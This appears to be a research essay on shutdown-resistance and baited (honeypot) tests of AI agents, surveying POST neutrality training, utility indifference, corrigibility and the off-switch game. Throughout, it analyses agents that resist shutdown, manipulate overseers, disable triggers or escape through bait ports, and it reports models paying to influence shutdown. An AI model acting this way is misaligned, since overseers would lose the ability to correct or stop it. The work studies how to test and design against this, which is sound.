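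To train such an agent, the authors have it repeat the same task many times without being able to tell which repetition it is in. They lower its reward for choosing a run length it has chosen often before. The reward for collecting a coin, which stands in for doing useful work, is

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *N* is the number of times the agent has already chosen this run length, *i* is the number of the current repetition, and *k* is the number of available run lengths. The coin has value *c*, and *m* is the largest total value the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by *m* removes the advantage that long runs get from containing more coins.

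Suppose there are two possible run lengths, λ is 0.9, and an agent on its third repetition has chosen the short run twice. Another short run multiplies its reward by 0.9, while a long run multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent would do well to alternate, but it can't remember its last choice. Its best policy is provably to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible in a run of that length.

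### What the training has achieved

Thornley and colleagues first tried this in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves from square to square. In one, the run ended after 4 steps unless the agent walked over a button that delayed shutdown by another 4. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs and to collect the best coins within reach. Training them didn't take many more runs than training ordinary agents.

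*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural-network agents and language models. The researchers measured neutrality by how unpredictable the agent's choice of run length was, from 0 if it always chose the same length to 1 if it split its choices evenly between two. On unfamiliar maps, ordinary agents scored 0 and the newly trained ones about 0.75. The new agents also collected 11% or 17% more of the value available in runs of the length they chose, depending on the training algorithm. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that random choice keeps agents from fitting the training maps too closely.

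The language models trained on 2,048 prompts that offered a choice of shutdown times. In one, a model could stop after 50,000 steps with an analysis scoring 5 or 3 out of 10, or after 100,000 steps with one scoring 9 or 7. Training aimed to make it choose randomly between the 5 and the 9 and avoid the 3 and the 7. On new kinds of task, the four models trained this way scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, against at most 0.06 for models fine-tuned with an ordinary reward. The four models also almost never picked the weaker piece of work available for a given shutdown time.

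A second set of prompts tested whether the models would accept lower scores to influence shutdown. In one example, a model has a 65% chance of stopping early with a legal brief that scores 3 and a 35% chance of stopping later with one that scores 9. It can write a script that changes the chances to 25% and 75%, but the effort lowers the scores to 1 and 7. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but makes the brief worse at either stopping time, so a score maximizer writes it and a neutral agent doesn't. A follow-up test used only prompts where the expected gain was small.

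| Model | Paid to influence shutdown: ordinary reward → new reward | Same, where the gain was small |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

These figures come from the October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The earlier version reported larger effects in two smaller models, with the average probability of interfering falling from 0.62 to 0.30 in one and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other. Those results turned out to depend partly on the order of the options, so the update reports new experiments with the order randomized.

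The training clearly moves the models in the intended direction, but on the main test all four still gave something up to influence shutdown in about two-thirds of their answers or more. More randomness alone doesn't seem to explain the change. The trained models still took the action at least 95% of the time when it improved their work without lowering the score at either stopping time. Two of them also fell below 50% on the small-gain test, which a drift toward random choice could not produce. But the models were only answering questions about hypothetical shutdowns.

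### Baiting an agent like this

A test of a neutral agent needs different bait. An agent trained to be neutral should press a delay button about half the time when pressing it has no downside, so touching the mechanism is weak evidence of a preference about shutdown. The evidence is stronger if the agent accepts worse results at every possible run length in order to change when shutdown comes. Testers therefore have to make interference worsen the agent's results whether shutdown comes early or late. If editing the shutdown script also sped up the task, a neutral agent would have a good reason to edit it. Testers also need many trials to tell random choice from a steady preference.

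Even an agent that clearly passed the test could still pose some dangers. In a reply to a reader of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of its authors concedes that a POST agent might create other agents to carry on its work if doing so looked worthwhile at every run length. The author adds that exact copies would share the original's neutrality, and that non-neutral agents would be hard to make.

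### Will the gaps close?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, agrees in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* that the desired behavior requires incomplete preferences. But he argues that such preferences tend to become complete in practice, an effect called trammelling.

Suppose an agent works near its shutdown button on 100 occasions. Someone presses the button on 40 of them, and the other 60 end in 30 poor results and 30 good ones. The agent prefers good results to poor ones but has no preference between a press and either kind of result. It could plan to cause a press on 10 of the occasions that would have had poor results, and to prevent a press on 10 others, where it then gets good results. There are still 40 presses, but now only 20 poor results and 40 good ones, which the agent prefers. However, its developers have lost control of the button on 20 occasions, even though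 the total number of presses is the same.

Thornley replied in the comments that trammelling can fill gaps in an agent's preferences but can't reverse preferences it already has. The plan is to train the agent never to choose an option that is worse for some shutdown times and better for none. If resisting shutdown always uses resources, it is such an option, so the agent already prefers not to resist. Wentworth was fairly optimistic too, but warned that a new decision rule wouldn't automatically preserve the gaps.

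Thornley's reply works well for an agent that only gives something up to stay on. It seems weaker against Wentworth's scheme, in which the agent chooses which runs leave the shutdown button unpressed, and so improves its average result in those runs. If the improvement outweighs the effort, the agent does no worse under the scheme, whatever the shutdown time. Testers could look for this scheme by giving an agent a chance to cause shutdown in one situation and to prevent it in another.

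### Does any of this show that AI will resist when it matters?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people have concluded too much from the theorems. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he examines the claim that it's hard to design a competent agent that would shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes only the unconditional preferences of an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that prefers to eat something disgusting it has picked up, but prefers to drop it if its owner objects. A request to shut down can change the agent's beliefs, because people who urgently want to shut it down may know that something terrible will happen otherwise. If a request lowered the value of continuing to run from 10 to 3, while the value of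 shutdown stayed at 4, the agent in the example would press the button itself. An agent that cares about human wishes would also distinguish between defying a request and obeying it, so it would violate Thornley's third assumption.

This is a good reason to distinguish tests in which somebody asks the agent to stop from tests in which it discovers that shutdown is coming. The request should also be credible. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that current models mostly stopped when they could verify a request, and usually complied less when they couldn't. But a request matters only to an agent that cares about what the request reveals. An agent that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible would learn that its operators were unhappy, but that needn't change how many paperclips it expected to make. Developers set bait to find agents with unintended aims, and Thorstad's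 reassurance is weakest for those agents.

Defenders of the argument can assume such indifference to human wishes, but Thorstad replies that they must then argue for it. Thornley argues that it would be hard to create agents that always do what people want. That is much weaker than the claim that an agent would cause a catastrophe after people had emphatically warned it not to. Thorstad remarks that the dog doesn't always obey either, "but he will not eat me". A catastrophe would also set back many goals, so the argument needs premises about what agents value and how strongly. Thorstad finds the existing experiments too limited to support those premises.

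A different theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have produced the best behavior in training. For each such goal that favors shutdown in an unfamiliar situation, they can construct many others that favor carrying on, at least if the agent is patient, so most of the possible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption that these goals are equally likely, because agents carry lessons over to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because none appeared in training.

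These objections undermine the inference from "agents will often have some reason to interfere" to "a dangerous agent will probably resist". The theorems are still mathematically valid, and testers can still draw the more modest lesson that an agent's behavior around a switch depends on what it expects from either outcome.

### What neutrality costs

If that step is weak, a remedy with serious drawbacks is harder to justify, and Thorstad argues that POST has such drawbacks. He compares a POST agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be richer if they haven't paid. This reasoning is mistaken because it ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Likewise, a POST agent does as well as it can for each possible run length but ignores the good it could do by making the run longer.

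The usefulness scores don't measure this loss because they compare the agent only with the best possible run of the same length. A model that picks the analysis scoring 5 half the time and the one scoring 9 the other half counts as perfectly useful, even though it averages 7 and could have scored 9 every time. Thorstad points out that the loss can grow without limit as longer runs become more valuable.

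*Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that its measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. The paper expresses the hope that companies could use ordinary training tasks and that the agents would work normally wherever they can't affect when they stop. Some loss is unavoidable, though, because an agent that won't give anything up to prolong its run must miss some opportunities that a longer run would bring. The loss is 0.4 of a point in the legal-brief example, but the paper doesn't measure it on realistic work, where an agent might need to ask for more time to finish something valuable.

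## Can the agent be paid to be indifferent to the test?

Thornley's proposal leaves gaps in an agent's preferences so that it has no preference about when its run ends. An older proposal, utility indifference, keeps the preferences complete and compensates the agent for shutdown within its own utility function. If shutdown would lower the agent's utility by 6, the function adds 6 whenever shutdown happens, so the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing shutdown. In a baited test, this compensation would remove the agent's incentive to avoid the trap.

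### From a detonator to a formula

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. A guard holds a detonator, ready to blow the AI up at any hint of defection. A capable AI that wanted to defect would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong's remedy is to make the AI value being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully. The AI may still defect, but it probably won't try to seize the detonator first, because an extra step would give its plan more ways to fail.

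Designers who knew how much the AI valued defection could set the two values equal by hand, but they would do better to lower the value of defection. Armstrong therefore looked for a rule that works on a utility function nobody understands. Suppose a quantum measurement sets off the explosives if the result is 1 and does nothing if it is 0. Group together all the possible worlds that have the same history up to the measurement. In each group, leave the utility of the worlds with result 0 alone, and change the utility of each world with result 1 from *u* to

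*v* = *u* − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

where U(E₁) is the average utility of the worlds in the group with result 1, and U(E₀) is the average for those with result 0. The subtraction takes away what the AI expected from the explosion, and the addition gives it what it expected from no explosion. The two averages are now equal. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before the measurement then don't depend on how likely the explosion is.

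One could instead make the AI believe that the explosives will never go off. Armstrong argues against this in a forum post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. A superintelligence might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and why, and change them back.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extended the idea to agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent judges its future values by its present ones, so it has a motive to manipulate the learning process unless it is indifferent.

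In *Corrigibility*, also from 2015, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong, put the payment into the form that most later writers discuss. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, and they study shutdown as a simple case. They wanted an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, has no reason to prevent or cause the press, builds other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise does its ordinary job.

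In their model the agent acts, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. Its utility is

U(a₁, o, a₂) = Uₙ(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button

U(a₁, o, a₂) = Uₛ(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does

Here a₁ is the agent's first action, o is what it observes, and a₂ is its second action. Uₙ is the normal utility function, which describes the agent's task. Uₛ is the shutdown utility function, which is high if the agent shuts down properly. The payment f(a₁) depends on the first action:

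f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | no press; a₁] − E[Uₛ | press; a₁]

E is the expected value, given the event after the bar and that the agent has taken action a₁. The payment equals the value the agent would have expected without a press, minus what the shutdown itself is worth.

To see what the agent will do, let *r* be the probability of a press after a₁. The expected utility of a₁ is

(1 − *r*) × E[Uₙ | no press; a₁] + *r* × (E[Uₛ | press; a₁] + f(a₁))

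Substituting the formula for f(a₁) turns the last bracket into E[Uₙ | no press; a₁]. Both parts of the sum now contain this quantity, so *r* cancels and the expected utility is E[Uₙ | no press; a₁]. The agent therefore chooses its first action as an ordinary agent would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. If somebody presses it, the first action has already fixed the payment, so the agent can only maximize Uₛ, and it shuts down.

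In the earlier example, continuing to run is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 4, so the payment for shutdown is 6. Preventing the press, causing it and leaving the button alone are then all worth 10. If interfering takes any effort, the agent leaves the button alone.

### The port with a payment

In the port example, the trigger plays the part of the person who presses the button. If the agent uses the port and no shutdown follows, it has a real connection worth 100. Shutdown is worth 0, so the payment is 100:

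EU(use the port) = (1 − *p*) × 100 + *p* × (0 + 100) = 100

Leaving the port alone is still worth 10, so the agent uses the port for any *p* below 1. Without the payment, it leaves the port alone when *p* is 0.9 or more.

With the payment, using the port is worth as much to the agent as a real connection. If that value is *V*, the agent uses the port exactly when *V* is greater than 10, so a pass shows that *V* is at most 10, however suspicious the agent is. Without the payment, a pass shows only that *V* is at most 10/(1 − *p*), which is 1,000 for an agent with *p* at 0.99. The payment also rules out fear of termination as the reason the agent left the port alone, which makes a pass much better evidence of what the agent wants.

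The payment also removes a reason to tamper with the trap. Suppose *p* is 0.95 and the agent loses 1 unit of utility by disconnecting the trigger. If the port turns out to be fake after the trigger is disconnected, the agent goes on with its task. Without the payment, disconnecting the trigger and trying the port is worth 0.05 × 99 + 0.95 × 9 = 13.5, so an agent that would otherwise have left the port alone does this instead. With the payment, it tries the port and leaves the trigger connected, much as Armstrong's AI ignores the detonator.

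But the threat of termination doesn't deter an agent that is compensated for being shut down. When developers announce that 95 of every 100 ports are bait, a moderately misaligned agent leaves them all alone. If they also compensate it for shutdown, it tries one and has a 5% chance of escaping. Developers should therefore offer compensation only where every port is bait, and hope the agent doesn't realize that they all are.

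The payment is undefined when *p*, the agent's probability that the port is bait, is exactly 1. An agent that is certain the port is bait assigns zero probability to using it and staying on, so the average utility in that case is zero divided by zero. Armstrong noticed the same problem and warned that it might cause errors. One reason for choosing a quantum measurement was that an AI can't predict the result, whereas an agent may recognize a fake port. Even when *p* is 0.999999, the payment depends on what the agent imagines would happen in a one-in-a-million case.

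The payment doesn't remove the hope of a better opportunity, either. An agent that expected to be released after passing, with an even chance of a connection worth 100 afterwards, valued restraint at 55. With the payment, it uses the port. But if that connection were worth 300, restraint would be worth 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 10 = 155, and the agent would wait.

Developers also need a utility function they can edit, which today's language models lack. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, offers a partial substitute. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes research by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau on agents that people interrupt during training. An agent trained with a standard algorithm called SARSA may learn to avoid situations that lead to interruptions, because it updates on the rewards it actually received.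 The remedy is to update it as if it had received the reward it expected from its best action. With this change, an agent wouldn't learn to avoid ports just because they had repeatedly shut it down in training. Arbital cautions that these agents are easy to interrupt because they can't reason about shutdown, which a general AI presumably could.

### How large should the payment be?

The payment in the formula is 100 only because this agent values a connection at 100. Developers can't see that value, so they might be tempted to guess it. The table compares some ways of setting the payment when *p* is 0.95 and leaving the port alone is worth 10. The aligned agent values a connection at 9, because connecting gains it nothing and wastes a little time.

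| Value of shutdown, including the payment | Aligned agent expects from the port | Misaligned agent expects from the port |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no payment) | 0.45, leaves it alone | 5, leaves it alone |
| Fixed at 10 | 9.95, leaves it alone | 14.5, uses it |
| Fixed at 100 | 95.45, uses it | 100, uses it |
| Whatever this agent expects from a real connection | 9, leaves it alone | 100, uses it |

A fixed reward of 100 ruins the test, because the aligned agent uses the port to collect it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows the same problem in a simple example where an AI has a 10% chance of having a faulty reward function. Its programmers have hard-coded it to obey a shutdown command if it is in a "button state", where the button works, but it may be able to avoid that state. A large fixed reward for shutting down makes the faulty AI shut down, but it also makes the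 sound AI shut down, which leaves the sound AI useless.

A payment fixed at 10 separates the two agents only while the task is worth 10. If a setback lowers the task's value to 4 and a connection's value to 3, the aligned agent expects 9.65 from the port, more than the task's 4, and sets off the trap. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 forum post, reproduces a text in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes this objection to matching the two utilities in advance. Soares and colleagues note that the utilities stop matching as soon as the agent's prospects improve or worsen.

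Carey's next version keeps up with such changes by compensating the AI with whatever it would expect to receive if it carried on from the button state. But the AI gets this compensation only once it is in that state. If going around the button would leave the faulty AI slightly worse off, it shuts down on command, and the person can get an average result of 0.9. If going around the button brings a small gain, perhaps because the AI can put the button's hardware to another use, the faulty AI goes around it. In 5% of cases this leads to a loss of 50, and nothing the person says can make the average result positive.

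An agent in a baited test could do the same. If it found an unmonitored wireless card and valued that route at 101, it would use the card and leave the port alone, and the developers would record a pass. If it valued the card route at 99, it would use the port.

Carey also considers keeping the AI exactly indifferent between shutting down and avoiding shutdown. Its options would then be tied, so its choice would often be undefined. A designer could let the person break the ties, but then the AI would defer whenever its actions might change the chance of shutdown. There would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

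Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, offer a method that doesn't require developers to know what the agent wants. Suppose an agent receives the same fixed utility *c* whenever some event happens, whatever else it does. They prove that it will behave as if it believed the event were impossible, as long as it can't affect the event's probability. The agent can't affect whether the developers made the port a trap. So they could give it *c* whenever the port is bait, even if it never touches the port. Both options then include *p* × *c*, which cancels out:

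EU(use) − EU(leave) = (1 − *p*) × (*V* − 10)

The agent uses the port if *V* is greater than 10, for any *p* below 1 and any *c*. However, an agent that becomes certain the port is bait is then indifferent to what it does, including whether it finishes its task.

Developers could also use this method to deter the agent. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. People check only 1% of its decisions, so it would do best by giving everybody a wristband. If its reward is constant whenever nobody checks, it acts as if somebody will always check. Similarly, an agent that received a fixed utility whenever a port was real would act as if every port were a trap.

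### Setting off the trap to avoid bad news

Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to illustrate another flaw in their formula. The agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching is worth 5. But the agent can build an arm that presses its shutdown button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, and because the agent considers only cases without a press, it values this plan at 10. It acts as if committing to press the button after tails could prevent tails. Soares and colleagues compare this to what the philosopher David Lewis called "managing the news".

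The port's value of 100 comes from the same mistake. The trap shuts the agent down exactly when the port is fake, so an agent that ignores shutdowns ignores the possibility of a fake port. At a *p* of 0.95, a port that is either real or simply dead is worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5. Adding a trap that fires if the port is dead raises this to 100, so the agent would have a reason to install the trap itself.

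An aligned agent could fail the test. Suppose its task has an even chance of being worth 20 or 0, and the agent is certain that the port is bait. Before starting, it writes a script that will use the port if the task fails. The run then continues only if the task succeeds, so the agent values the plan at 20 instead of 10. If the task fails, the log will contain what looks like an attempted escape, even though the agent has no interest in the network.

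The problem is worse if the agent can't press its own shutdown button. Soares and colleagues point out that it might commit to doing something destructive after any disappointment, so that people shut it down. It would also have a reason to manipulate people who might shut it down after good news.

Armstrong suggests a repair in a later note, *Indifference utility functions*. The designers add a tiny chance that the change from the normal to the shutdown utility function fails. The payment then depends on what the agent would expect if somebody pressed the button and the change failed. In the coin example, an agent whose arm presses the button would still have tails, worth 0, so building the arm is worth no more than watching.

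If the trap fires but the shutdown fails, the agent has a dead port and an unfinished task worth 10. The payment is therefore 10, as in the second row of the table, but it falls automatically if the task starts to go badly. The payment is also defined when *p* is 1, where using the port and leaving it alone are equally good for the agent.

This seems the better payment for a baited test, though it brings back some of the old ambiguity. At a *p* of 0.95, the misaligned agent gains 4.5 instead of 90 from using the port, so small losses matter again. If an agent with that *p* loses 1 by trying the port, it uses the port only if *V* is above 30. Without payment, *V* would have to be above 220.

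### An off-switch that nobody maintains

Even a well-designed payment gives the agent no reason to keep its off-switch working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. With slightly more effort, it could make the machines stop safely on a shutdown command. Suppose the project is worth 10 to the agent if it makes that effort and 10.01 if it doesn't, while a shutdown is worth 0 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they don't. The payment for a shutdown is then 10 if the machines stop and 1,010.01 if they don't. Whether or not anyone shuts it down, the agent ends up with 10 if it does the extra work and 10.01 if it doesn't, so it skips the work, however disastrous a shutdown would be.

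Arbital traces the problem to the subtraction in the payment formula, which makes the payment larger the worse the agent makes a shutdown. Its maxim is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". The flaw is hard to remove, because an agent that gave up anything to preserve its off-switch would no longer act exactly as if nobody would use the switch.

For the same reason, the agent doesn't prepare for shutdown. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* illustrates this with Bob, who is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it when he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he receives an extra £10 to make up for the delay. Bob has no reason to interfere with the button, but he won't take a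 route that passes close to both places if it adds even a second to his walk. Similarly, a compensated agent won't save its work or write notes for its successor if that slows its task at all.

The commenter thinks this solves the narrow problem of changing an AI's goal without giving it a reason to control the button. Others in the discussion object that *Corrigibility* considered only agents that maximize expected utility, so its failures don't show that the wider problem is hard. Both criticisms seem fair, but neither makes Bob plan ahead.

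The correction to the agent's reward that makes it indifferent may not last either. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent loses nothing by deleting the correction, and suggest adjusting it slightly so that the agent has a small reason to keep it. Armstrong expected that an AI redesigning itself would keep its indifference unless it had a special reason not to, but warned that this wasn't guaranteed.

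A baited test would miss all of this. The trigger works during the test because the developers have just installed it, and the log records only whether the agent used the port. To find these problems, testers would have to break the trigger and see whether the agent reports it, check whether the programs it writes obey shutdown commands, and look at the state of its work after a surprise shutdown.

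*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) examines a version of utility indifference that gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown. In a tiny fraction of cases, an invisible mechanism either jams the button or presses it, and the agent cares only about those cases. In those cases, pushing or guarding the button makes no difference, so the agent has no reason to do either. But it must be ready for both outcomes, which gives it a reason to build machines that obey the button.

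Taylor found two problems. First, the agent acts as if the button's state had nothing to do with whether people want to press it, so it will accept foolish bets. Second, if people would respond to a jammed button by bombing the AI, the agent has a reason to manipulate them into not bombing it. The second problem seems to affect Armstrong's repair too, because that repair also relies on imagining that the shutdown fails. A test built around the port alone would not reveal how the agent treats people who might cut the power by hand.

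### An agent that manipulates and then obeys

An agent can also undermine shutdown without wanting to influence it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives an example in which a person is equally likely to want an AI shut down or left running. The person asks for shutdown exactly when they want it if the AI leaves them alone, but may fail to ask if the AI manipulates them.

The AI's normal reward happens to be higher if it manipulates the person. An indifferent AI acts as if no shutdown request will come, so it manipulates them. It then obeys whatever they tell it, but sometimes a person who should have asked for shutdown doesn't, and loses 4. The person's average result is −1/4, whereas shutting down would have given 0. Taylor's version of indifference fails in the same way.

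Such an agent could leave the port alone, obey every command and pass the test. But suppose its work goes faster if it keeps sending the developers reassuring reports, and they gradually stop checking its alarms. The off-switch would still work, but the developers would no longer know when to use it.

Carey and Everitt define a stronger requirement, "shutdown instructability", which has three parts:

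- **Obedience:** if the person requests shutdown, the AI and any agents it has created shut down with certainty. This must hold even for requests that the person never actually makes.
- **Vigilance:** the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the AI continue would be worse for them than shutting it down. They may also request it at other times.
- **Caution:** shutting the AI down would, on average, leave the person no worse off than a neutral baseline. An AI that made itself indispensable would fail this condition.

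An AI that meets all three conditions can't make the person worse off than the baseline on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and the AI obeys. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which is no worse than the baseline on average if the AI is cautious.

Carey and Everitt prove that, under strong assumptions, utility indifference achieves a weaker form of this that covers only requests that actually occur. The proof assumes that indifference leaves the person vigilant and the AI able to obey, that shutdown is harmless, and that every instruction has some chance of occurring. The last assumption excludes cases like a port that the agent knows is bait. In their example, the vigilance assumption fails.

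The main addition for testers is that the requirement applies to the agent and its overseer together. Testers could plant a fault that warrants a shutdown and see whether people who have worked with the agent for a month still notice the fault and ask for the shutdown. They could also check what the shutdown would disrupt.

The requirement also protects people who change their minds. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it leaves the person at least as well off as shutdown would, even after any change in their wishes that doesn't make them less vigilant. An agent that manipulates people but correctly guesses what they want might serve them well for now, but it could fail them as soon as they simply want it to obey.

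Building such an agent is much harder than defining one. Whether a person is vigilant depends on what is actually good for them, so an algorithm that guaranteed vigilance would need their true utility function. Developers who had that function could tell the agent to maximize it instead. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan and agents that explain the consequences of what they propose, but nobody has shown that these always keep an overseer vigilant.

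## Does uncertainty about what people want make the agent leave the switch alone?

At best, utility indifference leaves an agent with no reason to touch or protect its off-switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a design that would give the agent a reason to keep the switch working. Their robot's only goal is to maximize a person's utility, but it doesn't know exactly what that person wants, so it can treat a press of the switch as evidence that it was about to do something wrong.

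### The game

The robot is considering some act, and it moves first. It has three options:

- **Act at once.** The robot bypasses the person, for instance by disabling the switch. The result is worth *U*, the value of the act to the person, which may be negative.
- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Defer.** The robot announces the act and waits. The person either lets it go ahead, which is worth *U*, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

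The person knows *U*, and the robot has only probabilities. Suppose it thinks the act is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. An informed person will let the act go ahead only if it is worth 10, so

EU(act) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

EU(switch off) = 0

EU(defer) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot defers, and it would lose 4 by disabling the switch. For any beliefs about *U*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from deferring, compared with the better of the other two options, is the smaller of

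P(*U* > 0) × E[*U* | *U* > 0] and P(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0]

The first quantity, 6 in the example, is the benefit the robot would miss by switching itself off. The second, 4 in the example, is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so a robot that faces an informed, rational person never does better by disabling the switch, and it does strictly worse if it thinks the act could be either good or bad. The game quantifies Thorstad's point that a request to stop can change what an agent expects from carrying on.

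The result holds even for a very confident robot, but the incentive to defer is smaller. If the act is worth 10 with probability 0.99 and −10 otherwise, the expected value is 9.8 for acting and 9.9 for deferring. The robot would then act without asking if waiting for an answer reduced the value of deferring by more than 0.1.

Designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants produces less value for the person, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

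### People who make mistakes

Now suppose the person errs at rate *e*, stopping good acts and allowing bad ones with that probability. Then

EU(defer) = 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

This is greater than 2, the value of acting, only when *e* is below 0.4, which is the chance that the robot's own best guess, that the act is good, is wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot defers exactly when it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

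People would often want an agent not to defer to whoever can reach its off-switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off-switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related result by Milli and colleagues that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. But the robot judges this by its own estimates. If it is certain what an act is worth, it gains nothing from letting a person decide, and if it also thinks the person might err at all, it does better to disable the switch.

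For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues separate the two influences:

gain from deferring = *σ*² × E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × P(correction)

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an act worth *U*, and *π*′ is its slope, which measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the act's value. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled its best guess at random. The robot defers only if its uncertainty and the person's responsiveness together outweigh that loss.

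### Replacing the person with a trigger

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a person pressing the switch with a lightning strike, which also stops the robot but has nothing to do with whether its action was good. If the robot models the person as a similarly random process, deferring to them is never better than its best alternative.

"The Off-Switch Game" doesn't discuss tripwires, but its model extends to them easily. Suppose the robot expects its act to be worth 2, and an automatic trigger replaces the person and shuts the robot down with probability 0.3, regardless of the act's value. Leaving the trigger connected is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and disabling it and acting is worth 2. So a robot that cares only about what people want has a reason to disable this off-switch. It had an incentive to defer to the person because the person's decision carried information about the act's value,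 which a random trigger doesn't provide.

Real triggers respond to something. Let *g* be the probability that the trigger stops the act if it is good, and *h* the probability that it stops the act if it is harmful. Then

EU(leave connected) = 0.6 × (1 − *g*) × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *h*) × 10 = 2 − 6*g* + 4*h*

This is greater than 2 when *h* is more than 1.5 times *g*. The same formula covers people:

| What can stop the act | *g* | *h* | Value of leaving it in control |
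|---|---|---|---|
| An informed person | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| A person who errs 20% of the time | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| A trigger that fires at random 30% of the time | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| A tripwire that fires at every attempt | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row describes a tripwire on a real exit. The tripwire reliably detects that the agent is leaving, but it doesn't distinguish a harmful departure from a useful one.

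Even a trigger that makes this distinction perfectly may give the robot a reason to disable it, because it ends the whole run. Suppose the rest of the run is worth *T* to people. If the robot leaves on a trigger that stops only harmful acts, it expects 0.6 × (*T* + 10) + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6*T* + 6. If it disables the trigger, it expects *T* + 2, which is better once *T* exceeds 10. A person could refuse a harmful act and let the rest of the work continue, which has an expected value of *T* + 6. A trigger that paused the run and asked someone would restore the incentive to defer, but it would be slower and depend on someone being available.

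*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result holds only if the description of the world leaves out both the agent and the shutdown signals. An agent in a baited test, however, has to reason about itself and the trigger.

### Is the bait itself a message?

One could reply that developers attach traps to acts they don't want, so a robot that finds a trap on an act can infer that people probably disapprove of that act.

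To test this reply in the extended model, suppose developers put traps on 90% of harmful acts and 10% of good ones, and the traps always fire. When the robot finds a trap, the probability that the act is harmful rises from 0.4 to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86. The act is now worth about −7, so the robot wouldn't do it even with the trap disconnected. If the robot can't see which acts have traps, it can use the formula with *g* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.9. Leaving any traps connected is then worth 5, while disabling them and acting is worth 2 (ignoring the rest of the run). So the reply is correct if trap placement depends closely enough on what people want.

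But this may fail in these tests. Developers who want to observe an agent's choices may put bait wherever it is easy to fake. If they turn 95 of every 100 ports into bait at random, finding a trap on one port doesn't indicate whether that port is worse than the others. The agent would learn something if it found out that people don't want it to use any port, but the developers in the port example have already forbidden this. An agent that believed them would learn very little more from the trap.

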